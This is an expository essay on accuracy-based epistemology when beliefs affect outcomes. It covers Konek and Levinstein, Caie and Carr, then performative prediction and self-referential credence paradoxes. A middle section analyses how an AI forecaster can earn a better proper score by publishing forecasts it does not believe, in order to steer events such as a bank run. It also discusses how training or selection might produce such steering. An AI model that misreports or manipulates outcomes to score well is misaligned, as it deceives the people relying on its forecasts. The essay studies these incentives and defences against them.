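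Konek and Levinstein need another principle to reach this verdict. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she has credence 0 in the child in front of her and credence 1 in each of the others. By those credences, her expected penalty is zero, and every alternative looks worse. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to defer to chance: if she knows the objective expected penalty of a state, she should use that figure rather than the one her own credences give. Emily's evidence still includes the child, so she should estimate that her credence of 0 incurs a penalty of 1.

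They acknowledge that this principle isn't fully general, because a bribe could reward false credences about the chances themselves. This problem seems more serious than they allow. Emily's fault is that she has ignored her evidence, and she can't detect that by consulting her credences. They do have an accuracy argument for deferring to chance: on every chance function compatible with her evidence, her expected accuracy is higher if she defers. But this argument assumes that her evidence should constrain her, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the bribed Emily is irrational.

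### The pill and the pair of socks

Joyce had given a similar answer to Caie in a 2013 talk, which Carr discusses. His answer draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and not the smaller sum beside it. Causal decision theorists say you should take both, because the money is already in place. But if someone offers you a pill beforehand that will make you take only the closed box, and the predictor will take this into account, they say you should swallow it, even though the choice it causes is irrational. Joyce suggests that adopting Caie's incoherent credences might likewise be a good act that results in a bad state.

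Carr replies that this doesn't work for the handstand. A student who makes herself certain of success ends up in a coherent state with a perfectly accurate credence, so Joyce can't call the act good but the resulting state bad. Her only fault is that she didn't conditionalise. Joyce would have to criticise her way of updating for that while recommending it for its accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein avoid the contradiction by not criticising her. Their test for states permits every credence in Leap, and so every credence in the handstand. At 0.5 she has no epistemic reason to move, because from there certainty has an expected penalty of 0.5 and her own credence has one of only 0.25. But if she moves anyway, the test permits her new credence too. The test protects coherence here, but it can't be used to explain what was wrong with the change.

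They also answer Carr's complaint that nonconsequentialist rules are not a means to accuracy. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present that she wants. You could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or you could pay attention to her and buy what you think she already wants. The pill may produce a better match, but only the second method is a good way of choosing presents. In the same way, they say, epistemic norms are a means of achieving accuracy by fitting credences to the world.

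This answer is convincing for Emily, because there is a child in front of her whatever she believes. It is less helpful for Bob, whose situation is more like having a partner who will want whatever you decide to buy, so you can't choose what to get by considering what she already wants.

### Credences that survive being noticed

Greaves also considered a deliberative version of epistemic decision theory, in which an agent should take into account which credence she is going to have before asking whether it is a good one. In Leap, if Bob expects to be 0.3 confident, he can infer that his chance is 0.3, and at that chance no other credence has a lower expected penalty. The same reasoning applies to any credence he might settle on, so the theory permits them all.

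Greaves applied this reasoning to a version of Alice's case in which her chance of promotion, like the actor's chance of getting the part, is one minus her credence that she will get it. If her credence is anything other than 1/2, Alice should wish she had a different one, so Greaves took 1/2 to be the only rational credence.

Konek and Levinstein agree with both verdicts. When an agent knows its credence x in a proposition and knows the response function f, their test for states approves of x exactly when f(x) = x. Judging credences as acts gives different results:

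| Case | Best to adopt | Rational to have |
|---|---|---|
| Leap: chance is x | 0 or 1 | any credence |
| Promotion: chance is 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Promotion certain if x is below 1/2, otherwise impossible | 1/2 | none |

In the last case there is no fixed point, and Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes. They compare her to Betsy, who must press one of two buttons whose payouts depend on her preferences. If Betsy prefers A, then A pays $50 and B pays $100. If she prefers B, then A pays $100 and B pays $50. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. Whatever she prefers, she knows that she should have different preferences. Konek and Levinstein blame such cases on the world, not on the theory of rationality.

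The comparison shows that their view doesn't create a new kind of difficulty. But a theory that rejects all of Alice's possible credences gives her no way to choose among them. The test for acts does rank them, so someone who wants advice on what to believe may still prefer that test.

Unique fixed points can also look arbitrary. In an example of Carr's, the chance of some proposition will be 0.5 above or below whatever credence you adopt, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. Carr uses this to object to measuring accuracy by distance from the chances, and says there is no reason to think the evidence supports 0.79. By Konek and Levinstein's test, however, 0.79 is the only rational credence. They could answer that someone who knows she has a credence of 0.79 has excellent evidence for it, since she can work out the chance. But she has this evidence only because she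 already has the credence, so it can't have led her to adopt it.

### Whose measure of accuracy?

The argument for propriety is open to question even when the facts don't depend on what anyone believes. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker 2017) starts from Lewis's reason for being immodest. If your own method of forming beliefs leads you to rate another as more accurate, then trusting your method means switching to the other one.

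They argue that this is persuasive because you can see, by your own standards, that you could do better. It therefore has to use the measure of accuracy you care about. Armod, for example, measures inaccuracy by unsquared distance and so expects certainty to be more accurate than his credence of 0.75. By Lewis's argument, he shouldn't combine this credence with this measure, but he could comply by changing either one. The argument therefore doesn't show that his measure is unacceptable. It also doesn't support strict propriety, because learning that some other credences are exactly as good as yours gives you no reason to switch.

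Blackwell and Drucker also offer a counterexample to Joyce's premise that any coherent credences could be the right ones for someone who knows the chances. The probability axioms allow someone to be certain both that the chance of p is 1 and that p is false, but nobody could arrive at these credences by learning the chances and following the Principal Principle. Credences about oneself provide more examples. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in p and is certain that this credence is 0.9. The agent may be coherent, but it couldn't have learned that its credences match the chances, because the present chance that its credence in p is 0.9 is zero.

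These counterexamples refute Joyce's premise as stated, but for penalties like Brier's he needs only a much weaker one. The Brier penalty treats each proposition separately and in the same way, so its total is proper if it is proper for a single proposition. Coins of every possible bias are enough to support the single-proposition case. If you know that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, your credence in heads should be 0.7, and a penalty on which some other credence did better would penalise you for having the right one. The objection about whose measure counts is harder to answer. Joyce can say which measures a theorist should use to assess other people, but he needs a separate argument that someone who doesn't share the theorist's measure is irrational for failing to do well on it.

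### Effects that an agent can't foresee

Caie later objected to the causal test too, arguing that many of the credences an agent could hold have no defined expected value.

Take someone whose only opinions are about whether it is raining. She can distinguish just two situations, rain and no rain. To find the expected penalty of adopting credence 0.7 in rain, she has to know how accurate that credence would be in each situation if she adopted it. But "it is raining" doesn't settle this. It is true in ordinary worlds, where her credence makes no difference to the weather, and also in odd worlds where it is raining but would not be if she were 0.7 confident of rain. She can't tell these worlds apart, so the expected penalty is undefined. The same is true of nearly every credence she might adopt. (Having 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is an exception, because those credences have the same penalty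 either way.)

Giving her more concepts doesn't help, because every new proposition she can think about also adds new sets of credences she might adopt. For each credence, there are at least two possibilities for what the weather would be if she adopted it. Three credences therefore allow eight combinations, ten allow 1,024, and there are infinitely many credences. Caie shows that, on plausible assumptions, the combinations outnumber the situations she can distinguish except in unusual cases. The sentence S is one of these exceptions, because a credence in S settles whether S is true. So the causal test gives a definite result for S but none for rain.

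Caie argues that when infinitely many options have no expected value, a consequentialist shouldn't simply forbid them and choose the best of the rest. If she can't compare an undefined option with a defined one, neither has a better claim to be the permissible one. He thinks the most defensible way to draw distinctions is to permit an option if it would be permissible on some way of filling in the missing values. But when infinitely many values are missing, we can fill them in so that every option has a better alternative. Caie argues that where there is no best option, all are permissible, as they presumably would be if you could name any sum of money and receive it. On this reasoning, every credence is permissible. A consequentialist who rejects it must still give all credences the same status.

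The agent can avoid the problem if she is certain that her credences don't affect the weather, because she can then ignore the worlds where they do. Caie replies that rationality shouldn't require anyone to start out certain of something that can't be known a priori. By his definition, a credence of 0.999 wouldn't be enough, because the remaining 0.001 covers worlds whose penalties she can't work out.

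That seems too strict. The Brier penalty for a single credence is always between 0 and 1, so those worlds can change its expected value by at most 0.001. If she thinks rain is 70 percent likely, she can still tell that adopting a credence of 0.7 (expected penalty about 0.21) would be better than adopting 0.2 (about 0.46). Caie's problem is therefore less widespread than he suggests, but it remains for an agent with no opinion about how the facts depend on her credences.

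Caie considers two other ways out. A consequentialist could say that agents don't control their exact credences, only which broad group of credences they end up in. There may then be few enough options for each to have an expected value. But judgments about groups don't carry over to their members. Suppose four sets of credences would have values of 5, 3, 1 and 7, and the agent can choose only between the first pair and the last pair. If she expects to end up with the set valued at 1 when she aims for the last pair, she should choose the first pair, although the best set is in the last. And if she chooses a group because she expects to avoid its worst member, this can hardly make that member rational. The theory therefore wouldn't determine which particular credences a person should have.

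Alternatively, an agent could maximise expected accuracy when it is defined and otherwise believe what her evidence supports. Caie doubts that this is plausible, and points out that anyone who accepts it must give up on explaining all epistemic norms by their consequences.

The nonconsequentialist quantity doesn't have this problem. To compare credences of 0.7 and 0.2, the agent needs only her current credence in rain and the distance of each number from 1 and 0. She needs no opinion about what the weather would be if she changed her mind. When she does have such opinions, as Bob and Alice do, the test for states can use them to work out the chances, but it doesn't require them.

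## What does an accuracy score reward when a forecast changes the outcome?

Someone who pays forecasters for accuracy, or trains AI systems to be accurate, can't easily separate Konek and Levinstein's tests for states from their tests for acts. A strictly proper score guarantees that a forecaster expects to score best by reporting honestly, but only if her report doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, she may do better with a report she doesn't believe.

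### A forecast of a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose the chance of a run is f(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x when the newspaper reports probability x. The only fixed point, where the reported probability equals the chance of a run, is 0.25.

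As with a credence, the expected Brier penalty of a report x is (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)), where f(x) is the chance of the event that results from making the report. The first term is the squared difference between the report and that chance. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when the chance is 1/2.

| Report | Chance of a run | Error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
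|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The calibrated report is 0.25, but a report of 0 has a much lower expected penalty. It adds 0.01 in error but calms the depositors, which reduces unpredictability by 0.0975. A forecaster of an ordinary event can reduce only the error, but this forecaster can also reduce the unpredictability, and the score rewards both reductions equally.

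A lower chance of a bank run is welcome, but the same incentive can also make a run more likely. Suppose the depositors are more nervous, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.6x. The fixed point is now 0.75, but the best-scoring report is 1, which raises the chance of a run to 0.9 and again has an expected penalty of 0.10. The forecaster gets a better score by making the outcome easier to predict, whether or not the outcome is good.

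### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it influences the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and thereby makes default more likely. They define two standards for a predictive model in such a setting:

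- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when we test each model on the data that it would itself bring about.
- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss when we test every model on the data that this one brings about.

For a single event and a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the first bank example, 0.25 is stable and 0 is optimal. Optimality corresponds to causal expected accuracy, and stability to Konek and Levinstein's test for states. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

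*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality. If the newspaper always reports 0.25, runs occur a quarter of the time, and no other constant report would have scored better on that record. If it always reports 0, runs occur a tenth of the time, and 0.1 would have scored better on that record, although publishing 0.1 would have changed the record.

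A stable forecast does not always exist. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has no fixed point because it has the same response function as the neurologist's machine.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

The bank is a typical case. Suppose the newspaper lowers its forecast from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of a run falls to 0.244, so the forecast is off by 0.004, which adds 0.000016 to the penalty when squared. The unpredictability falls by about 0.003, nearly 200 times as much. Close to a fixed point, the penalty for a small misreport grows with its square, while the gain from shifting the chance grows in proportion to the misreport.

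The actor is an exception. He does best at his fixed point because it is 1/2, where a small shift in the chance barely changes how unpredictable the outcome is. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such exceptions are rare. If we draw a smooth response function at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, then with probability 1 the best report is not a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that every strictly proper score fails for some response function with a unique fixed point, even one that dampens the forecast's influence.

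They also bound the damage. Suppose that when the forecast changes, the chance changes by at most L times as much. For the Brier penalty and a yes-or-no event, the best report x then satisfies

|x − f(x)| ≤ L × |x − 1/2|.

The report can therefore differ from the resulting chance by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times |x − 1/2|. Since |x − 1/2| is at most 1/2, the limits for L = 0.2 are 0.1 and 0.125. A forecaster reaches both if f is a straight line with slope 0.2 and fixed point 0.875, because the best report is then 1 and the resulting chance is 0.9. For the bank, where L = 0.6, the limits are 0.3 and 0.75, well above the actual distances of 0.1 and 0.25.

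Stronger influence also changes the kind of misreport that scores best. If f is a straight line with a slope above 1/2, as it is for the bank, the best report under the Brier penalty is always 0 or 1. With a smaller slope, the best report can be a milder exaggeration. For example, if f(x) = 0.6 + 0.2x, the fixed point is 0.75 and the best report is about 0.83.

Similar errors occur for events with more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear response functions for events with five outcomes and found the best report in 948 cases. Its average distance was 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy cases, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in practice.

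A different proper score could fix this for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that keep the best report as close to the resulting chance as one likes, given a limit on the forecaster's influence. The stakes in these scores rise exponentially with the probability. To keep the bank forecast within 0.01 of the chance, such a score has to penalize a small error near 2/3 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. The newspaper would then report 0.275, and the chance would be 0.265. But a system trained with such a score might learn very little about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this guarantee must have similarly uneven stakes, and that for three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

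### The Predict-O-Matic

These results concern a forecaster that chooses its reports to improve its score. Would training an AI system to predict accurately produce one? Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is a well-known statement of the worry that it would, though *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) traces the worry to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke. In Demski's story, a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions about anything. An intern points out that the machine can make stocks rise by predicting that they will, so there may be several predictions that would come true, and the machine must somehow pick one. A mathematician replies that training only adjusts the machine's outputs to look more like what has already happened, and doesn't search for predictions that would make themselves true. Demski leaves the disagreement unresolved.

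In ordinary training on recorded data, the outcomes have already happened, so no forecast can change them, and a model can reduce its accuracy penalty only by matching them better.

A learning method need not reward forecasts for influencing the data, even when they do. Suppose the newspaper starts by reporting 0, sees runs 10 percent of the time, and refits its forecast to 0.1. Runs then occur 16 percent of the time, so it refits to 0.16, then to 0.196, moving towards 0.25. Each refit picks the forecast that would have best matched the latest outcomes, treating those outcomes as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough and the forecast's influence is weak enough. For the Brier penalty and a single event, the influence is weak enough if the slope of f is below 1. If f jumps, refitting can continue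 forever without settling, as the neurologist's recalibrating did.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a large class of algorithms that revise their forecasts as outcomes come in. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same outcomes. If the average regret per round shrinks to zero, the algorithm converges to performative stability. (Where no single forecast is stable, it can at best settle on a mixture of forecasts.)

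Suppose the newspaper tries several policies for a year each and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. Always reporting 0 has an average penalty of 0.10 and always reporting 0.25 has one of 0.1875, so the newspaper keeps the first policy. Nobody intended to manipulate the depositors, and the forecaster needn't know that they exist. Training rewards influence when it compares forecasts by the outcomes that followed each of them, but not when it compares them on the same outcomes.

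Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its outputs rather than by fitting it to data, but an accuracy reward can encourage the system to influence an event only if its forecast can affect the world before the event is settled. For example, a model that answers questions about last year's elections can't affect who won. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters, with five strictly proper scores as rewards. Most of the trained models improved on the original. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, so proper scores can produce different forecasters even when they all reward honesty in theory.

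### Influence without an incentive

A method that doesn't reward influence can still produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank, the chance of a run is

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper refits repeatedly, any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any starting forecast above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A paper that happens to start at 0.65 will end up with a perfectly calibrated forecast and a bank that is very likely to fail. But this happens because of where it started, and a different start would have led to a safe bank. A forecaster that minimised its expected Brier penalty would report 1 wherever it started, and the chance of a run would be about 0.95.

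Hudson lists four ways in which a system might come to steer outcomes even if nobody sends a training signal through its effects on the world:

- The system might learn to search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or market competition might select the systems that have scored best.
- A system trained only on historical data might go on pursuing a good score in a setting where it knows that its predictions matter.
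- Developers might build powerful systems by a method that doesn't adjust them through gradients, that is, through small steps that reduce the loss.

Selection is the most plausible of these routes, because the newspaper that keeps its best-scoring policy is already doing it. The routes through search and historical data assume that the system has something like the goal of scoring well. Training on recorded outcomes gives the system no special reason to acquire that goal, but doesn't penalize it either, because a system that simply matches the data gets the same penalty as one that matches them in order to score well. So the mathematician's argument shows that ordinary training doesn't reward steering, but not that a trained system will never steer.

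Yoshua Bengio and others have tried to design a predictor, called Scientist AI, that avoids the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses the design, warns that an AI system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore require training to depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's starting assumptions. This rules out selecting models by how well they perform in use. It also rules out the newspaper's refitting, because the outcomes of published forecasts never become training data. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the training of current frontier models, which it says rewards them for the later effects of their outputs.

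Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that no direct training signal favours them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse by people. A disinterested predictor's forecasts can still affect the world, so the design includes a separate check that withholds an answer if releasing it seems too likely to cause harm.

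### Asking a different question

People who need public forecasts of open questions and want to pay for accuracy can try to remove the forecast's influence by changing what they ask. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, which lets cases rise, every forecast may turn out wrong. But the forecaster can instead give two probabilities of many cases, one with distancing and one without. If the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, neither probability depends on what the forecaster says.

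However, the forecaster can now influence the decision. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, scored here with the Brier penalty, one option has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25, and the decision-maker takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25. If she lowers her rating of the better option to 0.2, the decision-maker takes the worse one and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast is never tested, because the decision-maker doesn't take the better option. Boeken and colleagues prove that no score from a broad class that includes the usual ones is proper for conditional forecasts in general when there are no limits on how the forecaster may influence the decision.

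Hudson uses competition to solve the problem of the two options. Two forecasters predict the result of each option, and each one's score is the amount by which it beats the other. The decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster rates the better option at 0.2 and the other honestly says 0.5, the decision-maker still takes the better option, and the first forecaster loses by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If both say 0.2, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option brings no advantage, because it helps both forecasters equally.

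Hudson proves that when at least two forecasters all know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and each forecaster is honest about that option. The forecasters may still be somewhat dishonest about options that aren't taken. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those based on this kind of competition between forecasters can achieve this result.

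In an experiment, Hudson trained small models to predict the results of eight possible actions and deliberately let the training signal pass through the predictions' effect on the decision. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker took. But their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also mostly stopped models from steering the decision after they had learned to do so. This was a toy environment, and the theory assumes that the forecasters share the same information, which real rivals seldom do. The options must also be specific. If someone asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecaster can still influence what he orders.

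Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier proposed a class of scores for a model with audits that removes the incentive to manipulate. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the error and leaving out the unpredictability. For the bank, a report of 0 would then have an expected penalty of 0.01 and a report of 0.25 would have none. Nobody sees the chance itself, but one can estimate the squared error without bias from two or more outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a share s of n such outcomes are runs, the estimate is

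(s − x)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

This would work for a forecaster that covers many similar banks, but not for a single event such as an election. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another. In the bank with three fixed points, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an expected penalty of zero.

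## Is there always a consistent set of credences about one's own credences?

When a response function jumps, as it does for the neurologist's machine, there may be no forecast that a forecaster can still hold after making it. The sentence S, "my credence in S is below 1/2", has the same response function. So a coherent agent that knows whether its credence in S is below 1/2 has no credence in S that it can keep.

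An agent is unlikely to encounter such a machine. S is harder to avoid, because any agent that can describe its own sentences and credences can form it.

### How a sentence can be about itself

S seems to depend on the label "S", which someone could refuse to introduce. A standard result in logic, the diagonal lemma, shows that refusing wouldn't help. W. V. Quine's version of the liar sentence uses a trick that also works for credences:

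"yields a sentence that I doubt when it follows its own quotation" yields a sentence that I doubt when it follows its own quotation.

This is a recipe for building a sentence by writing the phrase in quotation marks after its own quotation. Following the recipe produces the original sentence. So the sentence is true if and only if the speaker doubts it, although it contains no label and no phrase like "this sentence".

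Logicians do the same thing with numbers. They give every sentence a code number, so editing a sentence becomes a calculation, and a language that can describe simple arithmetic can describe the editing. According to the lemma, for any property such a language can express, there is a sentence G for which arithmetic proves "G is true if and only if G's code number has the property". If the property is "my credence in the sentence with this number is below 1/2", then G is S.

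### What a ban would cost

We could try to design a language in which S can't arise, and *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) considers two ways to do so. One is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe credences only in sentences of the languages below it. The other treats "I am at least 0.7 confident that ..." as a phrase that must be completed with a particular sentence, much as "not" must be. The language then can't ascribe credence to whatever has a certain code number, so the lemma doesn't apply.

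Neither language can easily express the thought that Annie is certain that Billy has some credence other than 0 or 1, because the thought doesn't specify which sentence Billy has that credence in. A long list of claims about each of Billy's credences could replace a claim about all of them, but not a claim that at least one is of a certain kind. The hierarchy also splits Billy's credences into levels, whereas people ordinarily speak of someone's confidence in all sorts of things at once.

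Whether a sentence refers to itself can also depend on facts that the speaker doesn't know. In Campbell-Moore's example, a candidate called Smith declares that he has no high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. Smith then wins the election, so his remark was partly about itself. A ban on self-referential sentences would have to exclude his remark because of how people voted.

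A ban wouldn't even remove the problem. Suppose Alice will get her promotion if and only if her credence that she will is below 1/2. To describe her case, we have to add that equivalence to the restricted language by hand, and then the problem returns. Egan and Elga would say that Alice can't rationally come to believe the equivalence. Campbell-Moore replies that this answer doesn't work for S, because there the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

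### Certainty about one's certainties

Transparency requires an agent to know all its credences. Part of it is enough to cause a contradiction, as Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, show in a short proof. It uses the ordinary probability axioms and two further rules:

- If the rules prove a sentence, the agent is certain of that sentence.
- If the agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain of it.

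The diagonal lemma implies that there is a sentence λ that is true if and only if the agent is not certain of λ.

1. If the agent is certain of λ, then λ is false. This follows from the definition of λ, so the agent is certain of this conditional.
2. Suppose the agent is certain of λ. By the second rule, it is certain that it is certain of λ.
3. From lines 1 and 2, the agent is certain that λ is false.
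4. But its credences in λ and in not-λ can't both be 1. So the supposition is wrong, and the agent is not certain of λ.
5. That is the condition for λ to be true. We have now proved λ, so by the first rule the agent is certain of λ.
6. Line 5 contradicts line 4.

Line 5 requires the agent to be certain of something we proved using the second rule. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the contradiction therefore arises only if the second rule is an axiom, whose consequences the agent must be certain of. The proof doesn't rule out an agent that merely happens to be certain of all its certainties.

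This loophole doesn't help with S. An agent that knows which side of 1/2 its credence in S is on can't have consistent credences once it is certain of the equivalence that defines S, and that certainty requires only arithmetic.

Self-respect also leads to a contradiction when taken as an axiom. On the supposition that the agent is certain of λ, self-respect gives λ a credence of 1, but the supposition entails that λ is false. The agent must therefore give the supposition a credence of 0, which amounts to being certain of λ. But this proves that the agent is certain of λ, so it must also be certain of the supposition, which contradicts its credence of 0. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that this also counts against van Fraassen's principle of deferring to one's future credences, since an agent that learns nothing overnight may have the same credences tomorrow as today. They find one harmless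 principle, which is that an agent that is certain it is certain of p is certain of p.

Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* derives a paradox from still weaker assumptions. His principle is that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is itself 0. Let L be true if and only if the rational credence in L is 0. Then "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is equivalent to "L and L", and so to L. By the principle, the rational credence in L is 0, which makes L true. But a rational agent who has proved L should give it some credence above 0.

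Philosophers often respond to the liar paradox by giving up a law of logic, such as the law that every sentence is either true or not true. That wouldn't resolve Schechter's paradox, which uses no logic except simple rules for "and". We have to give up an assumption about credence instead, and proposals differ over which one.

### Credences without a single value

Campbell-Moore's own proposal adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, in which we evaluate sentences in stages. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls. Someone draws one, and an agent learns only that it isn't yellow. We begin with sentences that don't mention credences, such as "the ball is blue", and settle whether each is true in each possible world. We can then settle that the agent's credence in "the ball is blue" is 1/2, and next that the agent is certain this credence is 1/2. Later stages add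 verdicts but never reverse earlier ones, and eventually a stage adds nothing new.

Sometimes a sentence stays unsettled in some of the worlds. If three worlds are equally likely, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and unsettled in the third, we can only place the agent's credence in it somewhere from 1/3 to 2/3. S stays unsettled in every world, because we would first have to settle the agent's credence in S, which itself depends on whether S is true. We can therefore only place the agent's credence in S somewhere from 0 to 1.

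A drawback of this system is that the agent isn't certain of "S or not S". An "or" sentence is true only if we have settled that one of its halves is true, so this one remains unsettled too. Campbell-Moore recovers a form of transparency by rewording it: if it is *true* that the agent's credence in p is at least n, then the agent is certain that it is. The rewording avoids the contradiction because the theory never classifies as true any statement about which side of 1/2 the agent's credence in S is on. But anyone looking at the theory from outside can see that the agent doesn't have a credence below 1/2 in S, and so that S is false, which is a conclusion the agent can't be allowed to draw.

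A second version represents the agent by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member has precise opinions. The usual reason for using sets is that the evidence is too limited to support an exact probability, for instance about the climate in 2080. Campbell-Moore offers a different reason, which is that a theory of sets, unlike a theory of single functions, extends easily to sentences like S.

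A committee of two, one with credence 0 in S and the other with credence 1, shows how a set can handle S. If "my credence" refers to the first member's credence, S is true, and the right credence is 1. If it refers to the second member's, S is false, and the right credence is 0. Each member's credence leads to the other's, so the committee stays the same, although neither member could keep its credence alone. Both members obey the probability axioms, so both are certain of "S or not S", which improves on the staged theory. However, the committee must leave out the values in between. For example, a third member with credence 1/2 would make S false, and so would have to move to 0.

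### Suspending judgment

On one reading of a set of credences, the agent has an ordinary credence and it is indeterminate which one. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) prefers a reading on which the whole set describes a determinate attitude, suspended judgment. She takes comparisons of confidence to be more basic than numerical credences. Someone who suspends judgment about S may have no opinion about how it compares with a coin landing heads, so that she is neither more confident of S, nor less confident of it, nor equally confident of both.

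Suspending judgment seems a natural response to S, and it relaxes probabilism without abandoning it. But it helps only if the agent can't then work out whether S is true. If an agent that suspends judgment clearly has no credence in S below 1/2, then S is clearly false, and the agent should be certain of that.

Even if S is safe, we can build a new sentence that isn't. Let R be "my set of credences in R contains no number as high as 1/2". An agent whose set runs from 0 to 1 can see that R is false. It should therefore have credence 0 in R, but that would make R true. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, because the terms used to solve one paradox can be used to state another.

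Bowen answers that an agent should have an indeterminate attitude to such a sentence, and she represents this attitude by a set of sets of credences. One can then construct a sentence about indeterminate attitudes, and she gives the same answer one level up. This deals with each sentence, but one can always construct another. Her answer also means that she needs indeterminacy after all, which makes the case for treating S differently from R less clear. She defends the difference by arguing that more than one attitude can be appropriate to something indeterminate.

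### Revising without end

An agent could instead keep its credences precise and continually switch its credence in S between 0 and 1. The pattern of switching contains some information, even though it looks like failure. Campbell-Moore, extending work by Hannes Leitgeb, considers a rule on which the agent's next credence in a sentence is the proportion of stages so far at which the sentence was true.

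| Stage | Credence in S | S is | Share of stages with S true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | true | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | false | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | false | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | true | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | false | 2/5 |
| 6 | 2/5 | true | 1/2 |

The swings shrink, and the credence approaches 1/2. But a credence of exactly 1/2 makes S false, so the revisions begin again. The theory continues through infinitely many stages and beyond. It keeps ordinary logic and probability at each stage, but Campbell-Moore concedes that it is hard to identify any one stage as the correct one.

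There are also limits on how much of ordinary probability such a theory can keep. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, proved that an agent can consistently give every sentence the same credence as the claim that the sentence is true, even in a language with its own word for truth. His proof requires the addition rule for probabilities to hold only for finite lists of alternatives, not for infinite ones. Cieśliński and colleagues describe a system that is safe with the rule for finite lists. When they add the rule for infinite lists, the system remains consistent in the narrow sense, but it proves of each number in turn that it lacks some property, and also that some number has that property. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction.

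### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep a single, coherent set of credences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which contrasts probability with truth. Alfred Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Christiano and his colleagues showed that such a language can contain its own probability function if the function's description of itself is slightly imprecise.

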